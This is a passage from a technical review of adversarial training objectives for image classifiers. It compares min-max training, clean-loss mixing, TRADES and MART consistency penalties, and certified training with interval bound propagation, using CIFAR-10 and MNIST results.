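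### When several perturbations tie

Mądry and colleagues concluded from the theorem that the gradient at any exact maximiser, if it is not zero, gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss, meaning that a small enough step against the gradient lowers it. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* that this corollary is false. When several perturbations tie for the maximum, a step based on one of them can raise the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

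Cevher, a co-author of that paper, teaches a simple counterexample. The model has one parameter θ, the perturbation δ lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every perturbation gives a loss of 0, so all of them are maximisers. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1, where the gradient with respect to θ is 1. With a learning rate of η, gradient descent moves θ to −η. The loss at δ = 1 falls to −η, but the loss at δ = −1 rises to η, so the worst-case loss increases from 0 to η.

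The corollary's proof shows that the worst-case loss rises when the parameters move along the gradient, and wrongly concludes that it falls when they move the other way. At a kink, the loss can rise in both directions, as |θ| does from zero. By Danskin's formula, a step against a gradient g is sure to lower the worst-case loss only if g has a positive dot product with the gradient at every tied maximiser.

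In the |θ| example, no step could have helped because θ = 0 was already the best value. The same failure can happen when a good step exists. Suppose two perturbations tie, with parameter gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 1). A small step against the first gradient lowers the first loss but raises the second twice as fast. The weighted average 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−2, 1) = (0.1, 0.3) has the same positive dot product with both gradients, so a small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate.

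Latorre and colleagues base their remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on this idea. It finds several adversarial perturbations and combines their gradients into one update. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), a study of text classifiers, traces the flaw to relying on a single adversarial example, because making a model less sensitive to that example can leave it more sensitive to another.

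Cevher's *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* reports that attacks on the same image from different starting points ended at clearly different perturbations with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues found the same pattern. If many peaks are about equally high, a single PGD run is a reasonable attack, but their theory's condition that there is only one maximiser becomes doubtful.

Exact ties are probably rare, but near ties can cause the same trouble because training takes steps of finite size. In the example with two gradients, suppose the second loss starts 0.01 below the first. A step longer than 0.005 against the first gradient then leaves the worst-case loss higher than before. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of Danskin's theorem for approximate maximisers. However, its proof uses whole sets of maximisers, while an attack usually returns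 just one. It also still assumes that the loss is continuously differentiable.

The flaw seems to matter less in practice than one might expect. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, DDi was more stable than PGD and increased robustness faster early in training. But PGD performed better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which they say current theory cannot explain. Cevher also says that the lack of a guaranteed descent direction does not seem to matter in practice.

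Adding a clean term would not fix the proof. In the |θ| example, the clean input is δ = 0, where the gradient is zero. A clean weight of 0.5 would halve the step, but θ would still move the wrong way.

### What convergence theory proves

There is another route to a guarantee that does not rely on Danskin's theorem. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, analyse training with any attack at all, including one that finds poor surrogates. For a wide enough ReLU network, they prove that with high probability training reaches parameters θₜ at which

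L̂(θₜ) ≤ [lowest L\* near the starting parameters] + τ

Both losses are averages over the training set, and τ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The theorem adds a projection step that keeps the parameters close to their random starting values. In that region a very wide network is almost linear in its parameters, so training behaves much like a convex problem. Using an idea from online learning, the proof treats the changing surrogates as losses picked by an opponent, so the attack does not have to be optimal or even continuous.

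The left side of the inequality is the attacked loss, not the worst-case loss. A low value means that the training attack fails, but another attack might succeed. The theorem even allows an "attack" that returns every image unchanged, in which case it shows only that ordinary training achieves a low clean loss. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the training attack and leave extending it to other attacks as an open question. They also note that a stronger training attack gives a stronger guarantee.

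The result is useful only if the right side is also small. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, they show that it can be small if a related class of functions contains one that fits every allowed version of the training images. The attacked training loss then falls below any chosen τ with probability 0.99, and the projection step is unnecessary.

These theorems describe networks far larger than real ones. The width required for deep networks grows with R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷, where H is the number of trained layers and R sets how far the parameters may move. With R = 1, three layers and τ = 0.1, this expression is about 4 × 10¹⁴, before any constant factor. The width needed to fit the attacked images can also grow exponentially with the number of input values. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) avoids that exponential growth for ReLU networks, without the projection step. For an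 attacker that is itself a trained network, *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) derives how fast the adversarial loss converges as the number of training examples grows.

Gao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason that robust networks need to be large. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Some network architectures with a VC dimension of order n log n can fit any n training points. An architecture that can fit the points robustly, whatever their labels, must have a VC dimension at least of order nd, where d is the number of input values (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). This agrees with the 2017 experiments, in which small networks could learn clean images but failed against PGD.

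### The dispute over the clean term

If the goal is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, mixing solves a different problem, because under that objective training minimises the loss only on inputs that the adversary has chosen. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) made this objection in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, writing that adding the loss on clean data "fundamentally changes the optimization objective".

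Adding the clean loss to the objective can change which model scores better. Suppose model A has a clean loss of 0.6 and a worst-case loss of 1.4, while model B has 0.2 and 1.5. A is better under the min-max objective, which counts only the worst-case loss. With an exact attack and a clean weight of 0.5, the mixed loss is 1.0 for A and 0.85 for B, and B has the lower mixed loss at any clean weight above 0.2. A low mixed loss still limits the loss under attack, but less tightly than minimising that loss directly.

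Engstrom and colleagues raised the point while testing adversarial logit pairing. Their attack cut the released model's accuracy to 0.6%, although Kannan and colleagues had reported results for a different, unreleased model. This is poor evidence against the clean term in particular, because the method also added a pairing penalty and trained on attacks aimed at a specific wrong class. Engstrom and colleagues criticised the use of these targeted attacks as a second departure from the min-max objective.

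Mixing in a clean loss changes the objective, but researchers who do it want that change. On CIFAR-10 in 2017, training could not bring the worst-case loss close to zero, so a clean term was not redundant. The wide network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images when trained on PGD examples, compared with 95.2% when trained on clean images. On MNIST, where robust training brought the worst-case loss much closer to zero, clean accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%.

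Whether that loss of clean accuracy is too large depends on the share of inputs under attack. For the wide CIFAR-10 network, PGD training lowers accuracy on clean images by 7.9 points and raises accuracy on images attacked with 20-step PGD by 42.3 points. The PGD-trained and ordinary networks have the same overall error rate when about 16% of inputs are attacked, and the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes below that share.

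Defenders of the min-max objective can argue that an average is the wrong measure for security, since attackers choose which inputs to target. Mixing does not always improve robustness either, and later ImageNet experiments found gains from removing the clean images. The 2017 CIFAR-10 figures cannot settle the matter because they compare only clean weights of one and zero. They measure the drop in clean accuracy from training on adversarial examples alone, but not how much of it a mixed loss would recover.

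## The case for a clean loss with a consistency penalty

In the consistency approach, the model learns the correct classes from clean images alone, and a separate penalty discourages its predictions from changing when an image changes slightly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) used this idea in TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization), which they introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Their entry won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which drew about 2,000 submissions. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) treats TRADES and training on adversarial examples alone as the two widely popular objectives.

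### Clean error plus boundary error

Robust error is the share of examples for which the model gets at least one allowed input wrong. The clean image is itself an allowed input, so this can happen in two ways. Either the model already gets the clean image wrong, or it gets the clean image right but some allowed perturbation flips the answer. No example can be in both groups, so

robust error = clean error + boundary error

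Boundary error is the share of examples that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to change the predicted class. For any classifier, robust error is exactly the sum of clean error and boundary error. For example, one TRADES network classified 84.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 56.6% under 20-step PGD. Its clean error was 15.1%, its boundary error was at least 28.3%, and its robust error was at least 43.4%.

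Zhang and colleagues argue that the min-max objective may be a loose bound on robust error in complex problems and may not capture the trade-off between these two parts. They illustrate the trade-off with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that learns the stripes has no clean error, but an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%. Which classifier is better depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. (Whether real image data force such a choice is a separate dispute.)

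### From errors to a loss

Training needs a smooth substitute for these error counts. Suppose a two-class model gives a single score f(x), whose sign is the predicted class. Two inputs x and x′ get different classes when f(x)f(x′) is negative. Let φ be a decreasing loss, never negative, with φ(0) ≥ 1. Then φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 whenever the class flips, for any positive λ, and so

boundary error ≤ E [ max over allowed x′ of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) ]

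This bound also counts examples near the boundary that the model already gets wrong. Dropping the condition that the clean prediction is right removes the label y from the expression. The clean loss, which does use the label, bounds the other part of the error.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no bound of this form can be tighter for every data distribution and classifier at once. They also tested the bound by training a network to tell handwritten 1s from 3s. The two sides of the full bound differed by less than 0.007. They describe this gap as very small, but the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error.

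For more than two classes, the usual TRADES objective is

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The consistency penalty is zero when the two lists are identical and positive otherwise. The weight β appears as 1/λ in the original paper and as λ in some later ones, including *Robust Alignment*.

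PGD searches for the perturbation that maximises the KL term, usually in ten steps. It cannot start at the clean image, because the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero there and so has zero gradient. TRADES therefore starts from the clean image plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. As with the attacked loss, the penalty PGD finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

The theorem also no longer applies after the switch to KL, because the KL divergence is not an upper bound on the error count, as Yang, Kong and Kim acknowledge in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022). In a two-class problem, a perturbation that lowers the probability of the right class from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the prediction, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. A drop from 0.99 to 0.60 gives a KL divergence of 0.46 without changing the prediction.

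An attack on the KL term can produce a perturbation that changes the model's confidence without causing a mistake. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) tries to avoid such "pseudo-attacks" by generating adversarial examples to maximise the sum of the cross-entropy and the KL divergence.

### How the penalty differs from an attacked loss

When the model assigns probability 1 to the correct class on a clean image, the KL divergence equals the adversarial loss. TRADES is then a constant multiple of the mixed loss with a clean weight of 1/(1 + β), or one-seventh at β = 6. The two objectives differ when the model's prediction on the clean image is uncertain or wrong.

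Suppose a model in a two-class problem gives the right class of one image a probability of 0.90, but an attack lowers this to 0.40. The model gives the right class of a second image a probability of 0.10, and no allowed perturbation changes that. The mixed loss below weights the clean loss by 1 and the attacked loss by 6 to put the objectives on the same scale.

| | Right but fragile | Wrong but stable |
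|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Attacked loss | 0.916 | 2.303 |
| KL divergence | 0.551 | 0 |
| Clean loss + 6 × attacked loss | 5.60 | 16.12 |
| Clean loss + 6 × KL divergence | 3.41 | 2.30 |

The mixed loss is much higher for the second image, where the prediction is wrong, while the TRADES loss is higher for the first, where the prediction is fragile. Under TRADES, only the clean loss pushes the model to correct the second image. This follows from the error split, because the second image already counts as a clean error and attacking it adds no further error.

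The penalty can even push the model away from a correct answer. If a perturbation raised the probability of the second image's right class from 0.10 to 0.60, the KL divergence would again be 0.551, and training would push the two predictions back together. An attacked loss would never penalise a rise in the right class's probability.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the penalty can be estimated from unlabelled images because it doesn't use the label, so only the clean loss needs labelled data.

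### The effect of β

Zhang and colleagues varied β on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network. They trained with 10-step PGD at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and tested with 20-step PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 0.6 | 87.50% | 43.37% |
| 0.8 | 87.11% | 44.17% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
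| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β grows, each additional point of accuracy under attack requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2. Going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises accuracy under attack by only 6.0. The last step, from 4 to 5, lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 0.4, which is about the size of the variation between runs. Overall, β = 5 makes fewer mistakes than β = 1 only when attackers alter more than about 47% of inputs.

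On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same sweep raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because MNIST is an easier task.

The usual setting, β = 6, comes from experience, not from the theorem. Zhang and colleagues found that values from 1 to 10 worked well and chose 1 and 6 for their main experiments. Yang and colleagues also used 6 for TRADES on CIFAR-10. A weight well above 1 makes sense because the KL divergence is often small. In the linear example with weights (2, −1), the probability of the right class falls from 0.69 to 0.62 under attack. The clean loss is 0.371 and the KL divergence is 0.010, so even at β = 6 the penalty adds only 0.06.

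The main experiments used larger networks and included the mixed training of Kurakin and colleagues:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples alone | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| Mixed loss | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

TRADES with β = 1 beat the mixed loss on both measures, and Zhang and colleagues say the two require the same amount of computation. This is some of the most direct evidence for using a consistency penalty instead of mixing, but it covers only one version of the mixed loss, and a different clean weight might have done better.

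The advantage over training on adversarial examples alone has held up under AutoAttack. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, trained the same wide network with each method. TRADES had 84.3% clean accuracy and 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 86.1% and 46.3% for adversarial examples alone. So the usual setting of TRADES gives up 1.8 points of clean accuracy for a 5.5-point gain in robust accuracy.

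### Logit pairing and MART

Adversarial logit pairing came shortly before TRADES and also penalises a difference between clean and attacked outputs. The outputs it compares are logits, the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities. For a batch of m images, Kannan and colleagues minimised

J + λ · (1/m) Σᵢ D( z(xᵢ), z(x̂ᵢ) )

where J is the mixed loss, z gives the logits, x̂ᵢ is the surrogate for image xᵢ, and D is an L2 (Euclidean) loss. Their reasoning was that ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that an image and its surrogate belong to the same class, but not that the two are more alike than any other pair from that class.

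Unlike TRADES, logit pairing trains the model to predict the true labels of adversarial examples, and it generates those examples by maximizing the classification loss. On MNIST, it raised accuracy under PGD from 93.2% to 96.4% and clean accuracy from 98.5% to 98.8%. On SVHN, it raised accuracy under PGD by 2.5 points but lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points.

One of the paper's controls raises doubts about why pairing worked. Kannan and colleagues also paired random clean images, usually from different classes, and were surprised that this produced high robustness on MNIST and SVHN too. They suspected that the penalty was just making all the logits smaller. On MNIST, penalising the size of the logits directly worked better than pairing clean images. These results, together with the later attack that broke the ImageNet model, make logit pairing weak support for consistency penalties in general.

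A later variant, MART (Misclassification Aware adveRsarial Training), treats images differently depending on whether the model already gets them right. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, first trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10. It misclassified 13% of the clean training images. They then retrained it several times, changing the treatment of either these images or an equally large set that it had classified correctly:

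- Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed sharply reduced robustness. Doing the same to the correctly classified set had only a slight effect.
- Using FGSM instead of PGD on the misclassified images barely mattered, but it reduced robustness when applied to the correctly classified ones.
- Adding a KL penalty helped in both cases, but more for the misclassified images.

MART builds the last finding into its loss:

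BCE( p(x̂), y ) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x̂) ) · (1 − p_y(x))

Here p_y(x) is the probability of the right class on the clean image, so the penalty is strongest where the model is most wrong. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is the attacked loss plus a term that grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. MART has no clean loss, and it again uses the label for attacked images, so the wrong but stable image in the earlier example would have a BCE of 4.61 even though its KL divergence is zero.

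Yang and colleagues describe MART as a hybrid of PGD training and TRADES and note that it has no theoretical derivation. Their own method keeps the clean loss of TRADES but weights the penalty by how uncertain the model is about the right class under attack. The correctly classified but fragile image would get a weighting factor of 0.6, while MART gives it only 0.1. In their tests on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 85.9% with TRADES to 86.8% with their method, and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 54.3% to 55.0%.

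Independent results for MART are mixed. In Waseda and colleagues' experiments with the wide network on CIFAR-10, MART had higher clean accuracy than TRADES (86.1% against 84.3%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (49.1% against 51.8%). With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, MART was 2.4 points more robust than TRADES.

### Gradient conflict

A model can lower a consistency penalty by improving its attacked prediction or by making its clean prediction worse, since either can bring the two into agreement. The second option is a weakness that an attacked loss does not have.

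The linear example shows both effects. Per unit of learning rate, the clean loss adds (0.155, 0.062) to the weights. With β = 1, the KL penalty adds the sum of two updates:

- Moving the attacked prediction towards the clean one adds (0.027, 0.020), which is close to the direction of the clean update.
- Moving the clean prediction towards the attacked one adds (−0.032, −0.013), which is exactly opposite to the clean update.

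The sum is about (−0.005, 0.007). Its cosine similarity with the clean update is −0.22, so the penalty and the clean loss conflict. The clean and attacked losses nearly agreed in this example, but they can also conflict in deep networks.

Waseda and colleagues looked for the problem in deep networks. They started with a clean loss, an attacked loss and a penalty on the distance between the network's internal features for the clean and attacked versions of an image. The penalty's gradient conflicted with that of the classification losses for more than 40% of the parameters. Larger batches did not reduce the conflict, so it was not just noise from small batches.

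They then separated the two halves of the penalty with a stop-gradient, which treats one of the quantities as a constant when computing the update. Training only the clean features to match the attacked ones caused strong conflict, while training only the attacked features to match the clean ones largely removed it.

Removing the conflict did not reliably improve the network, however. The researchers also tried giving clean and attacked images separate batch-normalisation layers during training. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where gradient similarity is the average cosine between the two gradients:

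| Change to the penalty method | Gradient similarity | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| Stop-gradient | 0.68 | 82.47% | 45.21% |
| Separate normalisation | 0.14 | 84.35% | 47.96% |
| Both | 0.59 | 85.51% | 49.30% |

On its own, the stop-gradient nearly eliminated the gradient conflict but lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Waseda and colleagues explain that it also weakens the penalty, so clean and attacked features differ more and are harder to normalise together. The stop-gradient helped only when clean and attacked inputs had separate normalisation layers. Gradient conflict therefore cannot be the only reason that consistency penalties reduce clean accuracy.

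TRADES has the same conflict in many layers. A modified version with a one-way penalty and separate normalisation raised clean accuracy from 81.3% to 85.6% and left AutoAttack accuracy at about 48.5%. Without the stop-gradient that makes the penalty one-way, clean accuracy was only 82.1%, so the one-way penalty seems to matter. But the modified version also adds a labelled loss on attacked images. This makes it a mixed loss with an added consistency penalty, so its results are weak evidence for choosing one approach over the other.

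The full method, AR-AT, applies the one-way penalty to several layers of features and adds a small network that predicts the clean features from the attacked ones. With the wide network on CIFAR-10, it reached 90.9% clean accuracy, 6.6 points higher than TRADES, and 50.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.0 point lower than TRADES. The method may not carry over directly to networks without batch normalisation, such as transformers.

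### When TRADES looks more robust than it is

PGD accuracy can be a poor measure of how robust a TRADES model is. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some TRADES training runs end with far higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found a gap of just 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, with 56.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 54.3% under AutoAttack.

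The 2024 study attributes the large gaps to gradient masking. The gaps were more common with a low β, small batches, a high learning rate or many classes, and the usual β = 6 mostly avoided them. Some runs recovered by themselves later in training. The study proposes monitoring how well the attack converges and adding random noise to the training images when convergence looks poor.

Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal of this finding. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) had described the gradients of TRADES as relatively stable in the early epochs, when the clean loss dominates the objective, but that does not rule out trouble later in training. The finding also makes the low-β results in the original sweep less certain, since Zhang and colleagues measured them with PGD before AutoAttack existed.

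## The case for mixing in a certified upper bound

The objectives so far all rely on an attack, and a harmful perturbation that the attack misses has no effect on training. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a small MNIST network with 200 steps of PGD from 10 random starts and a perturbation budget of 0.1. The network still classified a handwritten 8 correctly, but an exhaustive search found an allowed perturbation that made it misclassify the digit as a 2.

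Certified training replaces the attacked loss with a certified upper bound, U, so the worst-case loss lies between the two:

L̂ ≤ L\* ≤ U

If U is below the earlier threshold of 0.693, the worst-case loss is too, which certifies the example as robust.

On hard datasets, training cannot bring U close to zero. If it could, a clean term would be redundant, as with the min-max objective. U is the true worst-case loss plus the slack in the bound, and a network can reduce the slack by responding less to its input, which also makes it less accurate. Gowal and colleagues found that certified networks had very sparse filters in their first layer, and concluded that the training strongly limits a network's capacity. A clean term counteracts this effect by rewarding the network for telling the classes apart.

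### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to compute U is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a range of possible values through the network. Each range has a centre μ and a radius r. At the input, the centre is the pixel value and the radius is ε. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b
r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A negative weight flips a range but does not make it narrower, so the radii always add up. A ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of a range gives the ends of the new one.

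In the earlier linear example with weights (2, −1), the margin has centre 0.8 and radius 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so IBP gives its exact range, 0.5 to 1.1.

At the output, IBP forms the worst-case logits by taking the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible score for every other class. U is the cross-entropy of these logits. If the right class scores between 1.5 and 2.5 and the only other class scores between 0.5 and 1.8, the worst-case logits are 1.5 and 1.8, and U = log(1 + e^0.3) ≈ 0.854. This is too high to certify the example, even if no single input produces both scores.

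The same problem occurs inside the network. Suppose an input between 0.4 and 0.6 feeds two identical ReLU units, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0. Under IBP, each unit has centre 0.5 and radius 0.1, so their difference has centre 0 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives the range [−0.2, 0.2]. The difference could reach either end only if one unit were at 0.4 and the other at 0.6, which is impossible because they share an input. If the network added 0.1 to this difference and used the result as its margin, it would classify every allowed input correctly, but IBP could not prove it.

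Gowal and colleagues remove some of the slack by bounding the difference between two logits directly instead of bounding each logit first. They accept the rest because IBP needs only about as much computation as two forward passes. On their small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD.

### The mixed objective and its schedules

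Gowal and colleagues minimise

α L(x) + (1 − α) U

where α is the clean weight, which they call κ. They change both α and ε during training. The clean weight starts at 1 and the budget at 0. After a warm-up period, α falls linearly to its final value while ε rises linearly to its target. On CIFAR-10, the warm-up lasted 5,000 steps and the transition 50,000, out of 100,000 in total. The researchers tried final clean weights of 0 and 0.5 and kept the better result, and they report that 0.5 works well in practice on all four of their datasets.

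When ε starts at zero, every range is a single point and U equals the clean loss, so training begins as ordinary training whatever the clean weight. Starting at the full ε can make the ranges grow very large. Suppose each unit has 100 inputs and weights with an average absolute value of 0.1, half of them negative. The positive and negative weights largely cancel in the centre of the range, but the radius depends on their absolute values, so it grows tenfold at each linear layer. A ReLU halves the radius of a range centred on zero, so the net growth is fivefold per layer, and after four layers a radius of 0.03 has become about 19. U is then almost all slack, and the easiest way to lower it may be to shrink the weights until every image gets the same answer.

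Gowal and colleagues saw training fail in this way on MNIST with a budget of 0.4. Without the ε schedule, none of their networks reached more than 11.35% accuracy, the score for calling every test digit a 1. The case for the clean-weight schedule is weaker. Gowal and colleagues say that lowering the weight slowly gives more balanced models with higher clean accuracy, but their ablation did not test this separately. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026) note that later researchers considered the clean-weight transition unnecessary. Those researchers used batch normalisation, special starting weights and an extra regulariser, which also shortened the ε schedule.

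With the schedules in place, networks learn weights that make the loose bound fairly tight. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone gave an upper bound of 68.4% on the trained network's robust error, and a solver that needs far more computation lowered the bound only to 68.0%. At 2/255 the difference was larger, with bounds of 55.9% from IBP and 50.0% from the solver. The 8/255 network had a certified accuracy of 32.0%, but its clean accuracy was only 49.5%, compared with 83.3% for ordinary training.

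### Combining the attacked loss with the bound

Networks trained on the attacked loss, by contrast, keep more of their clean accuracy but are very hard to certify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that a modern verifier, run on its adversarially trained networks, could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) therefore train on a loss between L̂ and U in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. They call a family of losses expressive if it rises continuously from L̂ to U as one coefficient goes from 0 to 1. This coefficient, written γ below and α in the paper, is the weight on the bound, not on clean data.

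Let m̂ be the margins of the correct class over each other class at the adversarial surrogate, and m̲ the lower bounds that IBP gives for those margins. The cross-entropy is ℓ(m) = log(1 + Σ e^(−m)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The table shows three expressive losses and their values in a two-class example with γ = 0.5, an attacked margin of 1 and a lower bound of −3, which give L̂ = ℓ(m̂) = 0.31 and U = ℓ(m̲) = 3.05.

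| Method | What it combines | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | Margins | ℓ((1 − γ) m̂ + γ m̲) | 1.31 |
| MTL-IBP | Losses | (1 − γ) L̂ + γ U | 1.68 |
| Exp-IBP | Logarithms of the losses | L̂^(1−γ) · U^γ | 0.98 |

The MTL-IBP loss is never lower than the other two at the same γ. De Palma and colleagues show that an earlier method, SABR, is also expressive. SABR runs IBP on a small box of radius γε, placed as close to the surrogate as possible within the allowed set.

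When γ is less than 1, any of these losses can fall below L\*, so minimising them no longer meets the original aim of minimising a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. Robustness has to be proved after training instead. De Palma and colleagues spent up to 30 minutes per image on this, using branch and bound, which splits ReLUs into their on and off cases and bounds each case separately.

#### The effect of the coefficient

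On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a higher γ traded clean accuracy for a smaller gain in certified accuracy:

| Method | γ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 0.5 | 53.62% | 35.11% |
| CC-IBP | 0.7 | 51.45% | 35.29% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.3 | 57.15% | 33.84% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.5 | 53.35% | 35.44% |
| SABR | 0.4 | 57.23% | 33.47% |
| SABR | 0.7 | 51.95% | 35.01% |

(The verifier had more time per image for the second MTL-IBP result, so a little of that gain may not come from γ.)

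Clean accuracy fell steadily as γ grew, but accuracy under attack and certified accuracy could first rise and then fall. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports a similar pattern for a related loss, with a budget of 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Lowering the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0005 raised clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply.

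The best coefficient also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, De Palma and colleagues got the best balance with γ near 0.5 for all three of their losses. At 2/255, the best values were about 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP. With so little weight on the bound, IBP alone could not certify any test images for the 2/255 MTL-IBP network, while branch and bound certified 63.2% of them. Giving U a small weight in the loss made the network easier to verify, but only with a much stronger verifier than the IBP used in training.

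Bringing the training loss closest to L\* did not produce the best networks in De Palma and colleagues' tests on held-out CIFAR-10 images, which approximated L\* with 15 seconds of branch and bound per class comparison. The networks with the lowest sum of clean and worst-case loss came from training losses that were too high on average at 2/255 and too low at 8/255. For CC-IBP at 8/255, a γ of 0.7 gave the closest match, but the table shows that it lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points compared with 0.5 and raised certified accuracy by only 0.2. Because the approximation is an upper bound on L\*, the 8/255 losses may have been closer to the true worst case than they seemed.

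#### A clean or an attacked partner

After its warm-up, MTL-IBP mixes the bound with the attacked loss and has no clean term. De Palma and colleagues compared this with mixing the bound with the clean loss. They replaced the attacked image with the unmodified one, which turns MTL-IBP into the objective of Gowal and colleagues with a constant clean weight. They also raised γ in the clean version to make its networks easier to certify.

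| Budget | Partner for the bound | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Clean loss | 81.22% | 36.09% |
| 2/255 | One-step attack | 79.70% | 62.67% |
| 2/255 | Eight-step PGD | 80.11% | 63.24% |
| 8/255 | Clean loss | 55.62% | 33.62% |
| 8/255 | One-step attack | 53.35% | 35.44% |
| 8/255 | Eight-step PGD | 53.30% | 35.19% |

At 2/255, using the attacked loss instead of the clean loss raised certified accuracy by 27 points and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. The bound has a tiny weight at this budget, so most of the robustness probably comes from the attacked loss, and a clean loss cannot supply it. The choice mattered much less at 8/255, where the clean loss gave 2.3 points more clean accuracy and 1.8 points less certified accuracy. A stronger attack brought little or no benefit at either budget. A weak attack does less harm when training also relies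 on U than in ordinary adversarial training, where FGSM alone gave no protection against PGD.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

IBP is a crude example of a convex relaxation, which replaces the graph of a ReLU with a convex region that contains it. Suppose a ReLU's input can lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. IBP allows every output from 0 to u, whatever the input. DeepZ allows only outputs between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). CROWN uses the same upper line, but its lower line is y = 0 if −l is larger than u and y = x otherwise. Because these bounds depend on the input, shared inputs can cancel. In the subtraction example, where both units are always on, DeepZ and CROWN give the exact answer, 0.

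Tighter relaxations usually train worse networks, contrary to what one would expect. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They scored each relaxation's tightness by how much it could certify on a normally trained MNIST network over a range of budgets. The budget was 0.3 for the MNIST results and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

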